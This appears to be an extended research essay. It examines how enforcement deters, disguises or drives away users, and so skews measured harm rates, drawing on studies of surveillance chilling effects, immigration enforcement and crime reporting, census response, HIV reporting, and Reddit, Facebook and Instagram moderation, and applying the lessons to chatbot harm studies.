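Surveys tend to suggest a larger effect than records of behaviour do. In a survey described by Strategic Study India (2016), about 87% of American adults knew of the Snowden stories, and 13% of those, or about 11% of all adults, said they had avoided using certain terms online. If those people had made a typical number of sensitive searches and then stopped completely, such searches would have fallen by about 11%, roughly twice the drop Marthews and Tucker measured. The two results are compatible if people avoided only some terms or only for a while, but some respondents may also have exaggerated their caution.

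In a survey of American writers by PEN, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, 28% said they had cut back on or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. The figure is a poor guide to the general public, because writers may have more reason than most people to research dangerous subjects, and PEN's respondents may care more than most about surveillance.

Penney's 415 raters predicted what they would do if they knew the government was watching, which is even less reliable than these surveys' reports of what people had already done. People often express strong concern about privacy and then give away personal information, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney also describes, the risk of having embarrassing behaviour published online had little effect on what people did. But the participants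 had some choice over whether to accept that risk, so those who minded most may have avoided it.

If a quarter of chatbot users said in a survey that they would stop asking about sensitive subjects, that would therefore be weak evidence that a quarter had stopped. The survey might still show which groups worry most.

### Who disappears from a harm study

Many people have lawful reasons to ask a chatbot about dangerous things. A journalist may be covering a bombing, a researcher may be studying extremist groups, a patient may want to know what dose of a medicine is fatal, and a mother may be trying to understand the videos her son has started watching. Classifiers are likely to flag some of these conversations by mistake, so the measured rate of misuse can fall when these people stop asking.

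The rate can move the other way when a study looks at one subject instead of all conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month about explosives, 100 of them with people planning harm. The classifier catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, making 278 flags. News of police referrals then deters a tenth of the innocent users but nobody planning harm. The number of flags falls to 258, but the share of conversations flagged rises from 2.8% to 2.9%. Dangerous conversations could therefore appear to have fallen by 7% when measured by the number of flags, or to have become slightly more common when measured by the share, although people planning harm were still having 100 conversations a month.

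A study of users at risk could also lose people it was meant to count, such as a patient who asks about a fatal dose because of suicidal thoughts. The Wikipedia study provides little evidence about such people because it covered terrorism, and the personally sensitive searches in the Google study are only a rough substitute.

A chatbot company's enforcement could frighten people more than NSA surveillance did. A conversation reveals far more about a person than a page view, users often have an account in their own name, and OpenAI has said publicly that it reports some users to the police. But probably far fewer people have heard about those reports than had heard about Snowden. Users who need advice also lose more by staying silent than readers lose by skipping an encyclopedia article, so they may be harder to deter.

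Curiosity may also outweigh fear of surveillance. Views of the Hamas article rose to 17 times their usual level during the 2014 war, a year after the disclosures. Penney suggests that people wanted to understand the war more than they worried about being watched, or that the war brought in readers who had never been worried. Similarly, a widely reported poisoning could prompt many more innocent questions to a chatbot about the poison than enforcement had discouraged, and a harm study covering that month would contain more false flags.

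## Crime reports, censuses and health records that also serve enforcement

A burglary victim who fears deportation may not call the police. The burglary is then missing from police figures, and anyone who relies on them will think the area is safer than it is. Criminologists can study this underreporting by comparing police records with surveys of victims. American governments have also tightened and loosened immigration enforcement at different times in different places, so researchers can compare people who faced a new risk with similar people who didn't. Studies of Wikipedia and Google had no such comparison, because the Snowden story reached everyone at once.

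### Police records and victim surveys

The main American source on unreported crime is the National Crime Victimization Survey. Its interviewers question about 240,000 people a year. They ask whether each person has been the victim of a crime in the past six months and, if so, whether the police know about it. The answers separate two things that police records combine:

crimes the police hear about = crimes committed × share reported

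In 2016, police learned of 44% of 5.4 million violent crimes and 35% of 15.8 million property crimes, or about 37% of the total, according to survey figures cited in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022). If that share had dropped to 30% the following year, police would have learned of nearly a fifth fewer crimes even if the number committed had stayed the same.

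Statisticians divide recorded crimes by the number of residents, which doesn't shrink when victims don't report crimes. Underreporting therefore always lowers the crime rate, whereas users leaving a chatbot can move its measured rate of harm in either direction.

The survey can't cover murder, and some victims won't tell an interviewer what happened. But *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) cites research that found the crimes people say they reported to the police closely match police records, especially in cities and suburbs since 2000.

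### Secure Communities

Gonçalves and colleagues used the survey to study Secure Communities, a federal programme that began in 2008. Local jails already sent the FBI the fingerprints of the people they booked for a criminal background check. Under the programme, the fingerprints also went to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with immigration records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, could then ask the jail to hold anyone it might deport. ICE detentions rose by 54% after the programme reached a county.

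The programme applied to people under arrest, not to victims, but many Latinos came to see any contact with the police as dangerous. In a 2012 survey, 44% of Latinos, and 70% of unauthorised immigrants, said they were less likely to report a crime against them because officers might ask about their immigration status or that of people they knew. They had some reason to worry, since about a fifth of the people jails handed to ICE had no criminal charge or conviction.

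Counties joined between October 2008 and January 2013, in an order that depended partly on technical limits and was largely unrelated to local crime rates. The researchers compared Hispanic residents of counties that joined early with those in the last quarter of counties to join. In the two years after a county joined, the share of Hispanics who were victims of a crime in a given month rose by 0.15 percentage points, from 0.9%. The share of those crimes that victims reported fell by 9.5 percentage points, from about 33%. Among non-Hispanics as a whole, neither figure changed.

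The table applies these estimates to 100,000 Hispanic residents in one month, counting one crime per victim.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 900 | 1,050 | +17% |
| Share reported | 33% | 23.5% | −29% |
| Crimes the police hear about | 297 | 247 | −17% |

By this arithmetic, crime rose by a sixth while the number of crimes reported to the police fell by a sixth. But when Gonçalves and colleagues estimated reported crime directly, they found no change, as did earlier researchers who used police records. The three estimates needn't fit together exactly, because each has its own margin of error. Either way, someone with only the police figures would have missed the rise in crime.

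The researchers argue that crime against Hispanics rose because victims became less likely to call the police, which made offenders less likely to be caught. This crime rose more in groups of counties where reporting fell further. Hispanics also made up a smaller share of the people arrested after the programme began. That fits the argument, since non-Hispanic offenders benefited from the drop in reporting and had little reason to fear deportation.

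The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The 2024 version of the paper implies that a 10% fall in reporting raises crime by about 5%, while a 2026 version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, puts the increase at 7.9%. Gonçalves and colleagues also cite a study that applied a different statistical method to the same survey and linked the programme to an 86% rise in violent crime against Latinos. Their own estimate for violent crime was 15%, which wasn't statistically significant.

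Chatbot companies don't depend on victims' reports in the same way, but they may lose the chance to help people who stop confiding in a chatbot. If a teenager in acute distress doesn't tell the chatbot, OpenAI has no reason to alert the parents. The measured rate of distress would fall even as the teenager's risk rose.

### Why people kept answering the survey

The comparison between police records and the survey works only if people who avoid the police still talk to interviewers. Gonçalves and colleagues checked response rates in neighbourhoods with many Hispanic residents and found no statistically significant drop after the programme began. Even if the small drop they measured was real and came entirely from Hispanic households that had suffered no crime, it would explain at most about a quarter of the rise in victimisation.

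The researchers found some sign that people were concealing their ethnicity. After the programme began, respondents were 3% less likely to describe themselves as Hispanic, which could explain at most another fifth of the rise. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for everyone in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods, regardless of the ethnicity they gave, and still found more crime and less reporting.

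Several features of the survey may have kept people in it. Interviewers stress that answers are confidential, can work in Spanish, and visit homes when they can't reach people by phone. The same population avoided the police but kept answering a government survey. This is encouraging for harm research, but the same would hold for chatbot users only if they believed that research and enforcement were as separate as the survey and the police.

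### When enforcement loosens

In July 2015 the federal government replaced Secure Communities with a programme that focused on people convicted of serious crimes. Jácome studied the effect of this change in Dallas, where police records include complainants' ethnicity. She compared complaints by Hispanic residents with those by Black and white residents of the same neighbourhoods from 2014 to 2016.

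Hispanics' reports of serious crimes rose by about 4% relative to other people's, or roughly 1,200 extra reports in a year and a half. The increase came from offences such as burglary and theft. Murders of Hispanics didn't rise, which is consistent with more reporting rather than more crime, because the police usually learn of a murder whatever the victim's family thinks of them.

Jácome had no victim survey for Dallas, so she had to rule out a real rise in crime by other means. The new programme gave offenders no new reason to commit serious crimes, the Hispanic share of arrests stayed about the same, and she found no sudden growth in the Hispanic population. If better reporting deterred some offenders, the 4% estimate would be too low. But it is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

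The amnesty of 1986, which gave legal status to about 2.7 million immigrants, had a larger effect. In *Silence of the Innocents*, Comino, Mastrobuoni and Nicolò (2020) used the victim survey from 1981 to 1994 to see whether these immigrants became more willing to call the police. The survey didn't record legal status, so the researchers used ethnicity as a proxy. About 18% of Hispanics in the cities they studied had applied for the amnesty, compared with a quarter of 1% of other residents.

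In 1987 and 1988, the rate at which Hispanic victims reported crimes rose by 3.6 percentage points relative to everyone else's. If applicants accounted for the whole change, their reporting rate must have risen by about 3.6 ÷ 0.18, or 20 points. Comino and colleagues conclude that it rose from 17% to 37%, close to the 39% among non-Hispanics. A small change in an average can therefore hide a large change in the group that has something to fear. If a company found a 1% drop in sensitive conversations across all users, the cause might be a 20% drop among a twentieth of them.

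Dividing by such a small share also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.6 points runs from about 1 to 6, so the rise among applicants could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. In cities with few applicants, where the amnesty should have caused no rise, the researchers estimated a rise of 2.1 points. The margin of error was too large to rule out a rise there as big as the one they attribute to the amnesty.

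Comino and colleagues found weaker evidence that the amnesty also protected immigrants from crime. Victimisation of Hispanics fell in cities with many applicants relative to cities with few, but mainly because it rose in the latter. They warn that a researcher who relied on police records could mistake a rise in reporting after an amnesty for a rise in crime. Similarly, if a chatbot company promised never to contact the police, its measured rate of harm could rise because users spoke more freely.

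Bier and Salazar (2025), in *Immigrants Cut Victimization Rates, Boost Crime Reporting*, also use the victim survey to compare immigrants with other people, and reach the conclusion in their title. That comparison doesn't show how enforcement affects reporting, because immigrants could report more crime than other residents on average and still report less when the risk of deportation goes up.

### Emergency calls

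Victim surveys take months to produce, so early evidence usually comes from calls to the police. The Denver Gazette (2025) reports that Los Angeles police logged about 44,000 calls for service in the two weeks after immigration raids began on 6 June 2025, down 28% from nearly 61,000 in the same two weeks of 2024.

That drop is too large for immigrants' fear alone to explain. Latinos make up about half of the city, so if nobody else had changed their behaviour, Latinos would have had to make less than half their usual number of calls. The police typically log a call when they send a car, and large protests kept officers busy in those weeks, so some calls may not have been logged. The figures also include noise complaints and other routine matters that people may not report when the city is in turmoil.

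Emergency calls in Chicago were 14% lower between 1 September and 27 October 2025, during a similar federal operation, than a year earlier. Firehouse's *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025) notes that violent crime had already been falling, which would reduce calls whatever people thought of the police.

Police violence can also discourage people from reporting crime. In 2004, police officers in Milwaukee beat a Black man named Frank Jude, and the story became public early the next year. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) estimated that, as a result, residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls over the following year or so, with the effect strongest in Black neighbourhoods. The American Sociological Association's *Police Violence Against Unarmed Black Men Results in Loss of Thousands of Crime-Related 911 Calls* adds that murders in the six months from March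 2005 were 32% higher than in the same months of 2004 and 2006. The researchers thought the drop in calls had made the city more dangerous, and Gonçalves and colleagues later made a similar argument about Secure Communities.

*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on one unusual week, the 47th after the story and the last in the data. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls. The Hamas article had distorted Penney's Wikipedia trend in a similar way. Zoorob also found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole when using methods that give less weight to distant weeks.

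Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, thanking Zoorob for finding the possible outlier and agreeing that it needed scrutiny. They returned to the original data and considered how temperature and season affect crime. They deserve credit for reopening the question, but a finding that depends on one week is weak support for a large effect.

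Research on more cities hasn't settled the matter. *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) examines 25 widely reported cases of police brutality in 22 cities and finds little evidence that they reduced emergency calls. The murder of George Floyd in May 2020 may have had a different effect. *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement*, by Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, describes a sharp drop in calls in eight cities afterwards. The drop lasted several months and occurred in white neighbourhoods as well as others.

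Their main measure was the number of calls for each gunshot that acoustic sensors detected. The sensors record gunfire whether or not residents call, so the ratio should show whether people have become less willing to call. Brown University's *The Ripple Effects of Police Violence on Community Reporting* describes later work on 13 cities, where calls fell while gunfire increased.

The magazine City Journal objects that the ratio may reflect less policing, not less trust. If officers withdrew and shootings increased, the ratio would fall even with residents calling as often as before. Less policing can't be the whole explanation, because the number of calls fell too. But people called about many things besides gunfire, and the pandemic and the protests had disrupted most of them. The Floyd evidence is therefore better than the Milwaukee evidence, though it doesn't isolate a loss of trust.

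### Censuses and population surveys

People face no penalty for answering a census honestly, and American law forbids the Census Bureau from sharing their answers with immigration authorities. Yet when the government proposed asking every household about citizenship in the 2020 census, many people expected immigrants to avoid it.

Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census*, used earlier data to estimate how much the question would reduce responses. The American Community Survey, a longer questionnaire that the bureau sends to a sample of households, already asked about citizenship, and the 2010 census didn't. Among households that received both, all kinds were less likely to return the longer form, but the gap was roughly 8 percentage points wider for households that might include a noncitizen than for the rest. The researchers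 predicted that the question would lower the national response rate by about 2 percentage points.

They also compared individual answers with government records. People listed as noncitizens in the records often skipped the citizenship question or answered "citizen". Some records may have been out of date, but the pattern looks like concealment by people who had stayed in the sample.

In the summer of 2019 the bureau sent a census form to about 480,000 households and included the citizenship question on half of the forms, chosen at random. About half of the households in each group replied, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Response was slightly lower with the question in some places, including areas with more noncitizens.

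The experiment is better evidence about the question itself, because the earlier comparison involved two very different forms, and immigrant households may have disliked the survey's length or its other questions. With about 240,000 households in each group, the bureau would probably have noticed a loss of 2 points. However, the Supreme Court blocked the question during the experiment, and the government then gave up on asking it, which may have calmed people. The experiment also couldn't measure any fear that had already spread to both groups through the news, since a household that distrusts the whole census will ignore either form.

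The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the American unemployment rate, also records where people were born. In 2025 it showed a puzzling fall in the number of foreign-born residents, from 53.3 million in January to 51.9 million in June by the Pew Research Center's count. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, put the fall between January and July at 2.2 million and attributed much of it to people leaving the country.

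Some immigrants certainly left, but the survey is poorly suited to counting them. The Census Bureau adjusts the results each month to match a total population it projected in advance. If immigrants refuse to take part, or say they were born in the United States, their estimated number falls and the estimated number of people born in the country rises to fill the gap. The survey seemed to show such a rise in 2025, although the number of adults born in the United States could not have grown that much within months.

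Other data suggest that departures explain only part of the fall. In January 2026 the economists Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson estimated from visa, border and deportation records that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the country than entered it in 2025. Even the higher number is about a fifth of the decline that Pew reported for the first half of the year. Their estimate is also uncertain, because nobody records most voluntary departures. Sampling error and deaths account for some of the rest, but refusals and false answers probably account for much of it.

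This affects how to interpret the earlier finding that Hispanics kept answering the victim survey under Secure Communities. Confidentiality may keep people responding while enforcement stays within familiar limits, but not when enforcement becomes much harsher. A study of harm in AI conversations could likewise look reliable for years and then, within a few months, lose the people who are most important to include.

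### HIV reporting by name

In the 1990s, American states argued over whether clinics should give health departments the names of people who tested positive for HIV. Opponents predicted that people at risk would stop taking the test. *Effect of HIV Reporting by Name on Use of HIV Testing in Publicly Funded Counseling and Testing Programs* (Nakashima and colleagues, 1998) compared the number of tests in six states before and after reporting by name began. Testing rose in four states. It fell by 2% in Michigan and by about a tenth in Louisiana, in line with earlier trends in both states.

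The totals could hide avoidance by smaller groups, and testing among people who inject drugs did fall in some of the states. A simple before-and-after comparison can also miss a deterrent effect if demand for tests is growing for other reasons.

North Carolina ended anonymous HIV testing in most of its counties in 1991 and kept it in the others. *HIV test-seeking before and after the restriction of anonymous testing in North Carolina* (Hertz-Picciotto et al., 1996) compares the two groups. Testing increased in both, but faster where people could still remain anonymous. Some of that difference may have come from people who drove to another county to avoid giving their names, in which case the state lost fewer tests than the comparison suggests. Losing anonymity seems to have put some people off testing, but far fewer than opponents of reporting had feared.

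### What makes people stay away

The severity of the penalty seems to matter most. After Secure Communities began, Hispanic victims, including citizens, became about 30% less likely to report a crime to the police. In contrast, the number of HIV tests changed very little when people faced the prospect of appearing on a health department's list. Most chatbot users who break a rule risk losing an account, which is a mild penalty. A police referral is far more serious, and people may react to the worst outcome they have heard of, even if it is rare.

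The people concerned also have to be *aware* of the enforcement. Internet searches related to deportation rose by 25% after Secure Communities began in a county, according to research that Gonçalves and colleagues cite. Muchow and Amuedo-Dorantes (2020) used Google searches to track awareness of immigration enforcement in Los Angeles from 2014 to 2017. As awareness increased, calls about domestic violence fell in districts with more Latino noncitizens. For chatbots, the date of a widely read news story may therefore matter more than the date a company changed its policy.

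Trust depends on who makes a promise and whether they can keep it. Some local police forces tried to reassure immigrants who helped with investigations, but had limited power to protect them from federal agents. Interviewers for the victim survey could reassure people more easily because they had no part in enforcement. A chatbot company is in a worse position than either, because users have to believe that when it does research, it will ignore the same things it looks for when it enforces its rules.

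*Need for the service* can outweigh fear. Under Secure Communities, Hispanic victims reported about a third fewer of the property crimes they suffered, but Gonçalves and colleagues found no significant fall in reporting of violent crimes. Someone in danger may have no choice but to seek help, whereas the victim of a bicycle theft loses little by staying silent. Still, people who need help don't always ask for it, as the domestic violence calls in Los Angeles show, and workers sometimes stay silent about physical danger too. The economics site Econofact reports that Secure Communities led to fewer complaints about workplace safety and more injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers.

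Chatbots differ most from the police in the *alternatives* people have. A burglary victim has only one police force to call, and an immigrant who wants to avoid it must go without help, but a chatbot user can switch to another company's chatbot within a minute or run a model on a home computer. Even a mild fear of enforcement could therefore drive away many people who don't care which chatbot they use.

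## What users of social platforms do when moderation tightens

When a social platform tightens its rules, some users stop breaking them, some reword their posts so that the platform's software misses them, and some move to another site. All three responses reduce the number of posts the platform flags, just as deterrence, concealment and exit reduce the number of flagged conversations in chatbot logs. Researchers can sometimes tell the three apart on social media because the posts are public and many people keep the same username when they move.

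### Reddit's bans of 2015 and 2020

In the summer of 2015, the discussion site Reddit closed several of its forums, called subreddits, for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to mock overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with fewer subscribers. Members of the closed forums could still post elsewhere on Reddit.

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, followed 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 who had done so in r/CoonTown. They paired each person with another Reddit user who posted in some of the same subreddits and whose account had a similar age, popularity score and number of posts. In July 2015, 2,278 subreddits shut down to protest Reddit's dismissal of a popular employee, and activity fell in both groups. Without the comparison group,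 the researchers might have attributed that decline to the bans on the two subreddits.

To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to find the 100 words that most distinguished each banned forum from the rest of Reddit. They then checked how people used each word and kept only the clearest hate terms, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Among members who stayed on Reddit, use of these words fell by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown, relative to the comparison group.

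Some members left. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting, twice the share in the comparison group. In r/CoonTown, 19% stopped posting, compared with 16% of similar users, and 21% deleted their accounts, compared with 13%. If the people who left had used the most hate words, the average would have fallen even if nobody who stayed had changed how they wrote.

The researchers concluded from Reddit's data alone that the ban had "worked for Reddit", but added that it probably hadn't made the internet as a whole less hateful. In other work, they had found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site with few rules.

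Even for Reddit, falls of 81% and 91% probably overstate how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the 2017 study included posts in the banned forums. If someone wrote 80 hate words a month in r/fatpeoplehate and 20 elsewhere on Reddit, their total would fall by 80% after the forum closed, even if they kept posting elsewhere exactly as before. Consistent with this, the 2017 study found no significant change in former members' use of hate words in the subreddits where they became much more active after the ban.

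Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a later ban, in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums. They analysed 1.8 billion comments, counting only those made outside the closed forums. Former members' use of slurs there fell by about 20% relative to other users. Most of the fall remained when the researchers compared people within the same discussion, so neither a move to politer forums nor stricter moderators can explain most of it.

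The two bans involved different forums, years and word lists, so the closed forums may not account for the whole gap between 20% and the earlier figures. But a similar error could easily occur in a harm study. If a chatbot company shut down a role-play feature that produced most of its violent conversations, the measured rate of such conversations would drop sharply even if users behaved the same everywhere else.

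The 2020 ban also didn't drive people away. Former members were no more likely than other users to stop posting, and the most active of them wrote 5% to 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suspect that people used fewer slurs because they no longer spent time in places where slurs were normal, not because they feared punishment. If so, the ban reduced harm by closing those places, and a threat of enforcement that left them open might not have had the same effect.

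### Deleted comments on Facebook

Facebook's enforcement is closer to a chatbot company's, because software evaluates each comment and Facebook acts against the person who wrote it. A classifier scores comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score is above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. If it is above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment, warns the author, and suspends repeat offenders from posting for a day.

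*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used the deletion thresholds as a natural experiment. A comment scoring just above the threshold is almost the same as one scoring just below it, so their writers should be similar too. If the writers behave differently afterwards, the deletion is probably the reason. The data covered 412 million comments by American adults in the summer of 2022.

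People without a recent violation whose comments scored just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next seven days. Deletion reduced that number by 0.12, or about half. People also posted about 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13. By rough arithmetic, violations per comment fell by only about a quarter, and the rest of the drop in violations came from people posting less.

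The effect on the number of comments faded over four weeks until it was too small to distinguish from zero. People whose comments Facebook had deleted still had 0.19 fewer violations over the four weeks. More than half of that reduction seems to have come in the first week, so the effect was probably weakening, although the two estimates come from different samples.

Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on what its author did later. Facebook sent warnings only with deletions, so many authors may not have noticed that their comments were hidden.

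The researchers concluded that deletion makes people follow the rules more closely. However, they counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment. Facebook's enforcement records would look the same whether someone had stopped making threats or had learned to phrase them so that the classifier gave them a lower score. To tell the difference, someone would have to read a sample of the comments that Facebook left alone.

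For most of these people, real restraint is the more likely explanation. They learn little from a single warning about what the classifier flags, and an angry commenter loses almost nothing by leaving out a threat. A fraudster warned by a chatbot company has more to gain from working out what triggered the warning.

### Coded words on Instagram and TikTok

Disguise is easier to see among Instagram users who promote eating disorders as a way of life. Instagram blocked searches for several of their tags and attached warnings to others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings became more elaborate over time. The communities that used the altered spellings showed 15% to 30% more participation and support, and their posts contained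 more toxic material and more about self-harm.

A researcher who searched only for the original tags would have missed these posts and might have concluded that the restrictions had worked. The study doesn't show that the restrictions made anyone more ill, though. The most committed users may have adopted the new tags fastest, in which case their posts would have been more extreme anyway.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) provides evidence that weak moderation increases harm. It compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. People on all three expressed worries and looked for support, but groups that encouraged anorexia formed more easily where moderation was weaker, as on Twitter/X. Different kinds of people may choose each platform, so moderation may not be the only cause. The two studies are compatible, because restrictions can reduce the harm on a platform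 while making the remaining harm harder to count.

People also disguise lawful speech. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed creators who alter or replace words in their videos and captions. The creators did this when posting about harmless subjects that they thought TikTok's software would flag. They wanted to avoid undeserved penalties and shadowbanning, where a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them.

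In the University of Illinois interview *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher who studied self-censorship said that people of all backgrounds do it. Those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the study's examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators.

Some people use the coded words even when they don't fear censorship. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that the practice had spread to subjects that TikTok was unlikely to censor, where people used it to be creative, to comment on society or to signal their politics.

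An altered spelling is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing. If a company trained its classifier to treat such spellings as suspicious, it would catch some people it had been missing, but it would also flag many people lawfully discussing sexuality or racism. The false-positive rate would rise most for groups that already feared unfair treatment, and some of their members might stop raising these subjects.

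### What a word list misses

A fixed word list misses hate speech that uses new words. If everyone who used a listed slur replaced it with a new one, measured hate speech would fall to zero. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledged that their lists missed hateful posts that used other words. They also tried the full lists of 100 words per forum, which included terms such as "IQ" that people often used in racist arguments. With the full list, measured hate speech among former r/CoonTown members fell by 59%, compared with 81% on the shorter list. Some of them may have dropped the slurs and kept making the same arguments, although the full list also contains words with innocent uses.

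Di Lizia and Shevchenko used a dictionary that includes common misspellings of slurs, but they accept that people could have invented new terms. They doubt that this explains much of the 20% fall, because the ban came without warning and people would have struggled to agree on new words. They also point out that Reddit had punished forums rather than individuals, so members had little reason to disguise what they wrote. The first argument is weaker than the second, because slur use took about ten weeks to settle at its new level, which is long enough for new words to spread.

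*When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) tracks the words peculiar to each of 15 banned subreddits, such as slang and in-jokes, instead of a general list of hate words. People who avoid slurs may keep using their community's slang, so it can show that a group is still active. The results varied across the subreddits.

The other method uses a classifier that judges text by its meaning. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) chose a model trained to recognise hostility expressed through stereotypes and coded language, because they argued that communities that had learned to evade moderation would use a lot of such language. This kind of model should miss less than a word list does, but people can still get past it by writing something that shows no sign of hostility.

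Word lists can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, used keywords to find Voat posts about moving there from Reddit, which users had no obvious reason to conceal, then had a person check a sample. The keywords found only 13% of such posts, and about 80% of the posts they flagged were about something else.

### Communities that moved

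Two communities that Reddit banned or restricted set up their own websites, which allowed researchers to follow them off Reddit. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020, and many moved to a site the forum had been advertising. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner. Reddit banned it in November 2017, and a former core member then set up a replacement.

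Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared activity in the 120 days before each move with that on the new site in the 120 days after. They fitted trend lines before and after the move, as Penney did for Wikipedia. The first three rows of the table give the immediate change as a share of the daily average before the move. The last two compare totals for the two 120-day periods, calculated from the study's counts of posts and users.

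| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers per day, immediate change | −30% | −150% |
| People posting per day, immediate change | −65% | −116% |
| Posts per day, immediate change | −55% | −73% |
| People who posted, 120-day total | −52% | −87% |
| Posts, 120-day total | −10% | +15% |

Two of the falls for r/Incels exceed 100% because the forum had been growing quickly, so by the time of the ban the trend line was well above the average for the previous four months.

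Both communities lost most of their daily activity at the time of the move, but posting recovered. Over 120 days, users of the new incel site wrote more than r/Incels users had in the 120 days before the ban, though there were only an eighth as many of them. The totals are rough, because the Reddit data have gaps and the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 caused a surge on the Trump site. Even so, the 73% drop in posts, taken alone, would give a misleading idea of how much the incel community was still writing.

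Posts per person rose after the move because the heaviest users were the ones who moved, not because moving made them more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found usernames that appeared on both Reddit and the new sites, 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit. The matched members of r/The_Donald had written an average of 127 posts there, compared with 37 for all its users. After the move, a typical matched member posted about 40% less.

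The researchers used a classifier to rate the toxicity of posts that mentioned a favourite target, such as "leftist" for the Trump supporters and "feminism" for the incels. The toxic share of these posts rose by about 42% among the Trump supporters and did not change significantly among the incels. Among matched Trump supporters who had written toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%, so the increase wasn't only due to who had moved.

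Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because Reddit's moderators no longer restrained members. If they are right, some members were already more hostile than their Reddit posts showed, so a study of r/The_Donald before the move would have underestimated hostility. A study that used only Reddit's data after the move would have found that the community had almost disappeared.

### Newer evidence on migration

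Ahmed counted activity in the matching Voat communities in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Activity rose from 180 posts and comments to 46,750 after the ban of r/fatpeoplehate, and from 3,727 to 36,051 after the 2018 ban of r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory. Ahmed couldn't link individual accounts, so some of the new activity may have come from people who were already on Voat or who joined for other reasons.

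These data also show a rate and a count moving in opposite directions. In the Voat community for r/fatpeoplehate, the share of activity about moving between platforms fell from 3.8% to 0.6% after the ban, during a mass migration. Total activity grew so much that the number of such posts and comments still rose from about 7 to about 260. A researcher who published only the rate would have wrongly reported a collapse in talk of migration.

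The effects also reached communities that hadn't moved. Tomašević and colleagues studied six Voat communities on general subjects like games, technology and funny pictures through four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. Toxicity in these communities doubled. In most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became central members, so the change came from the number of newcomers rather than from a few people taking over. They treated everyone who arrived after a ban as a likely migrant, though some will have found Voat by themselves. But if many were migrants, Reddit's data would have shown an improvement while conversations about video games on Voat became more hostile.

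Migration doesn't always last. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) describes a study of academics who left Twitter for Mastodon, a smaller network, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Many returned because Mastodon was not a good enough substitute. A researcher whose data ended a month after the sale might have counted them as permanent losses. Similarly, Reddit users may have stayed after the 2020 ban partly because no other site offered as much. Di Lizia and Shevchenko saw no sign of a large move elsewhere, but had no data from other platforms to check this.

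*The Big Ban Theory* (2026) makes such checks easier with a public dataset that pairs users' Reddit posts from before several bans with their Voat posts from afterwards. For r/GreatAwakening, it also includes people who stayed on Reddit, so researchers can compare the two groups. The dataset matches people by username, so it misses anyone who chose a new name to avoid recognition.

### How chatbots differ

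The Reddit researchers knew whom to follow because everyone in a banned forum had posted there in public. Chatbot users don't belong to forums, and a company can't use its logs to identify a group of likely offenders before the classifier has flagged them. It can follow the people it has warned, as Facebook could, but only while they keep using its service. Outsiders can't match usernames either, because the conversations are private.

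Privacy also changes how people disguise what they want. A coded tag on Instagram has to be obscure enough to get past the software but familiar enough for other users to find, so researchers can learn it the same way users do. Someone talking to a chatbot needs no shared code, because no other user has to understand the request. An altered spelling is at least visible in the text, but a scammer who claims to be training bank staff may write exactly what a real trainer would.

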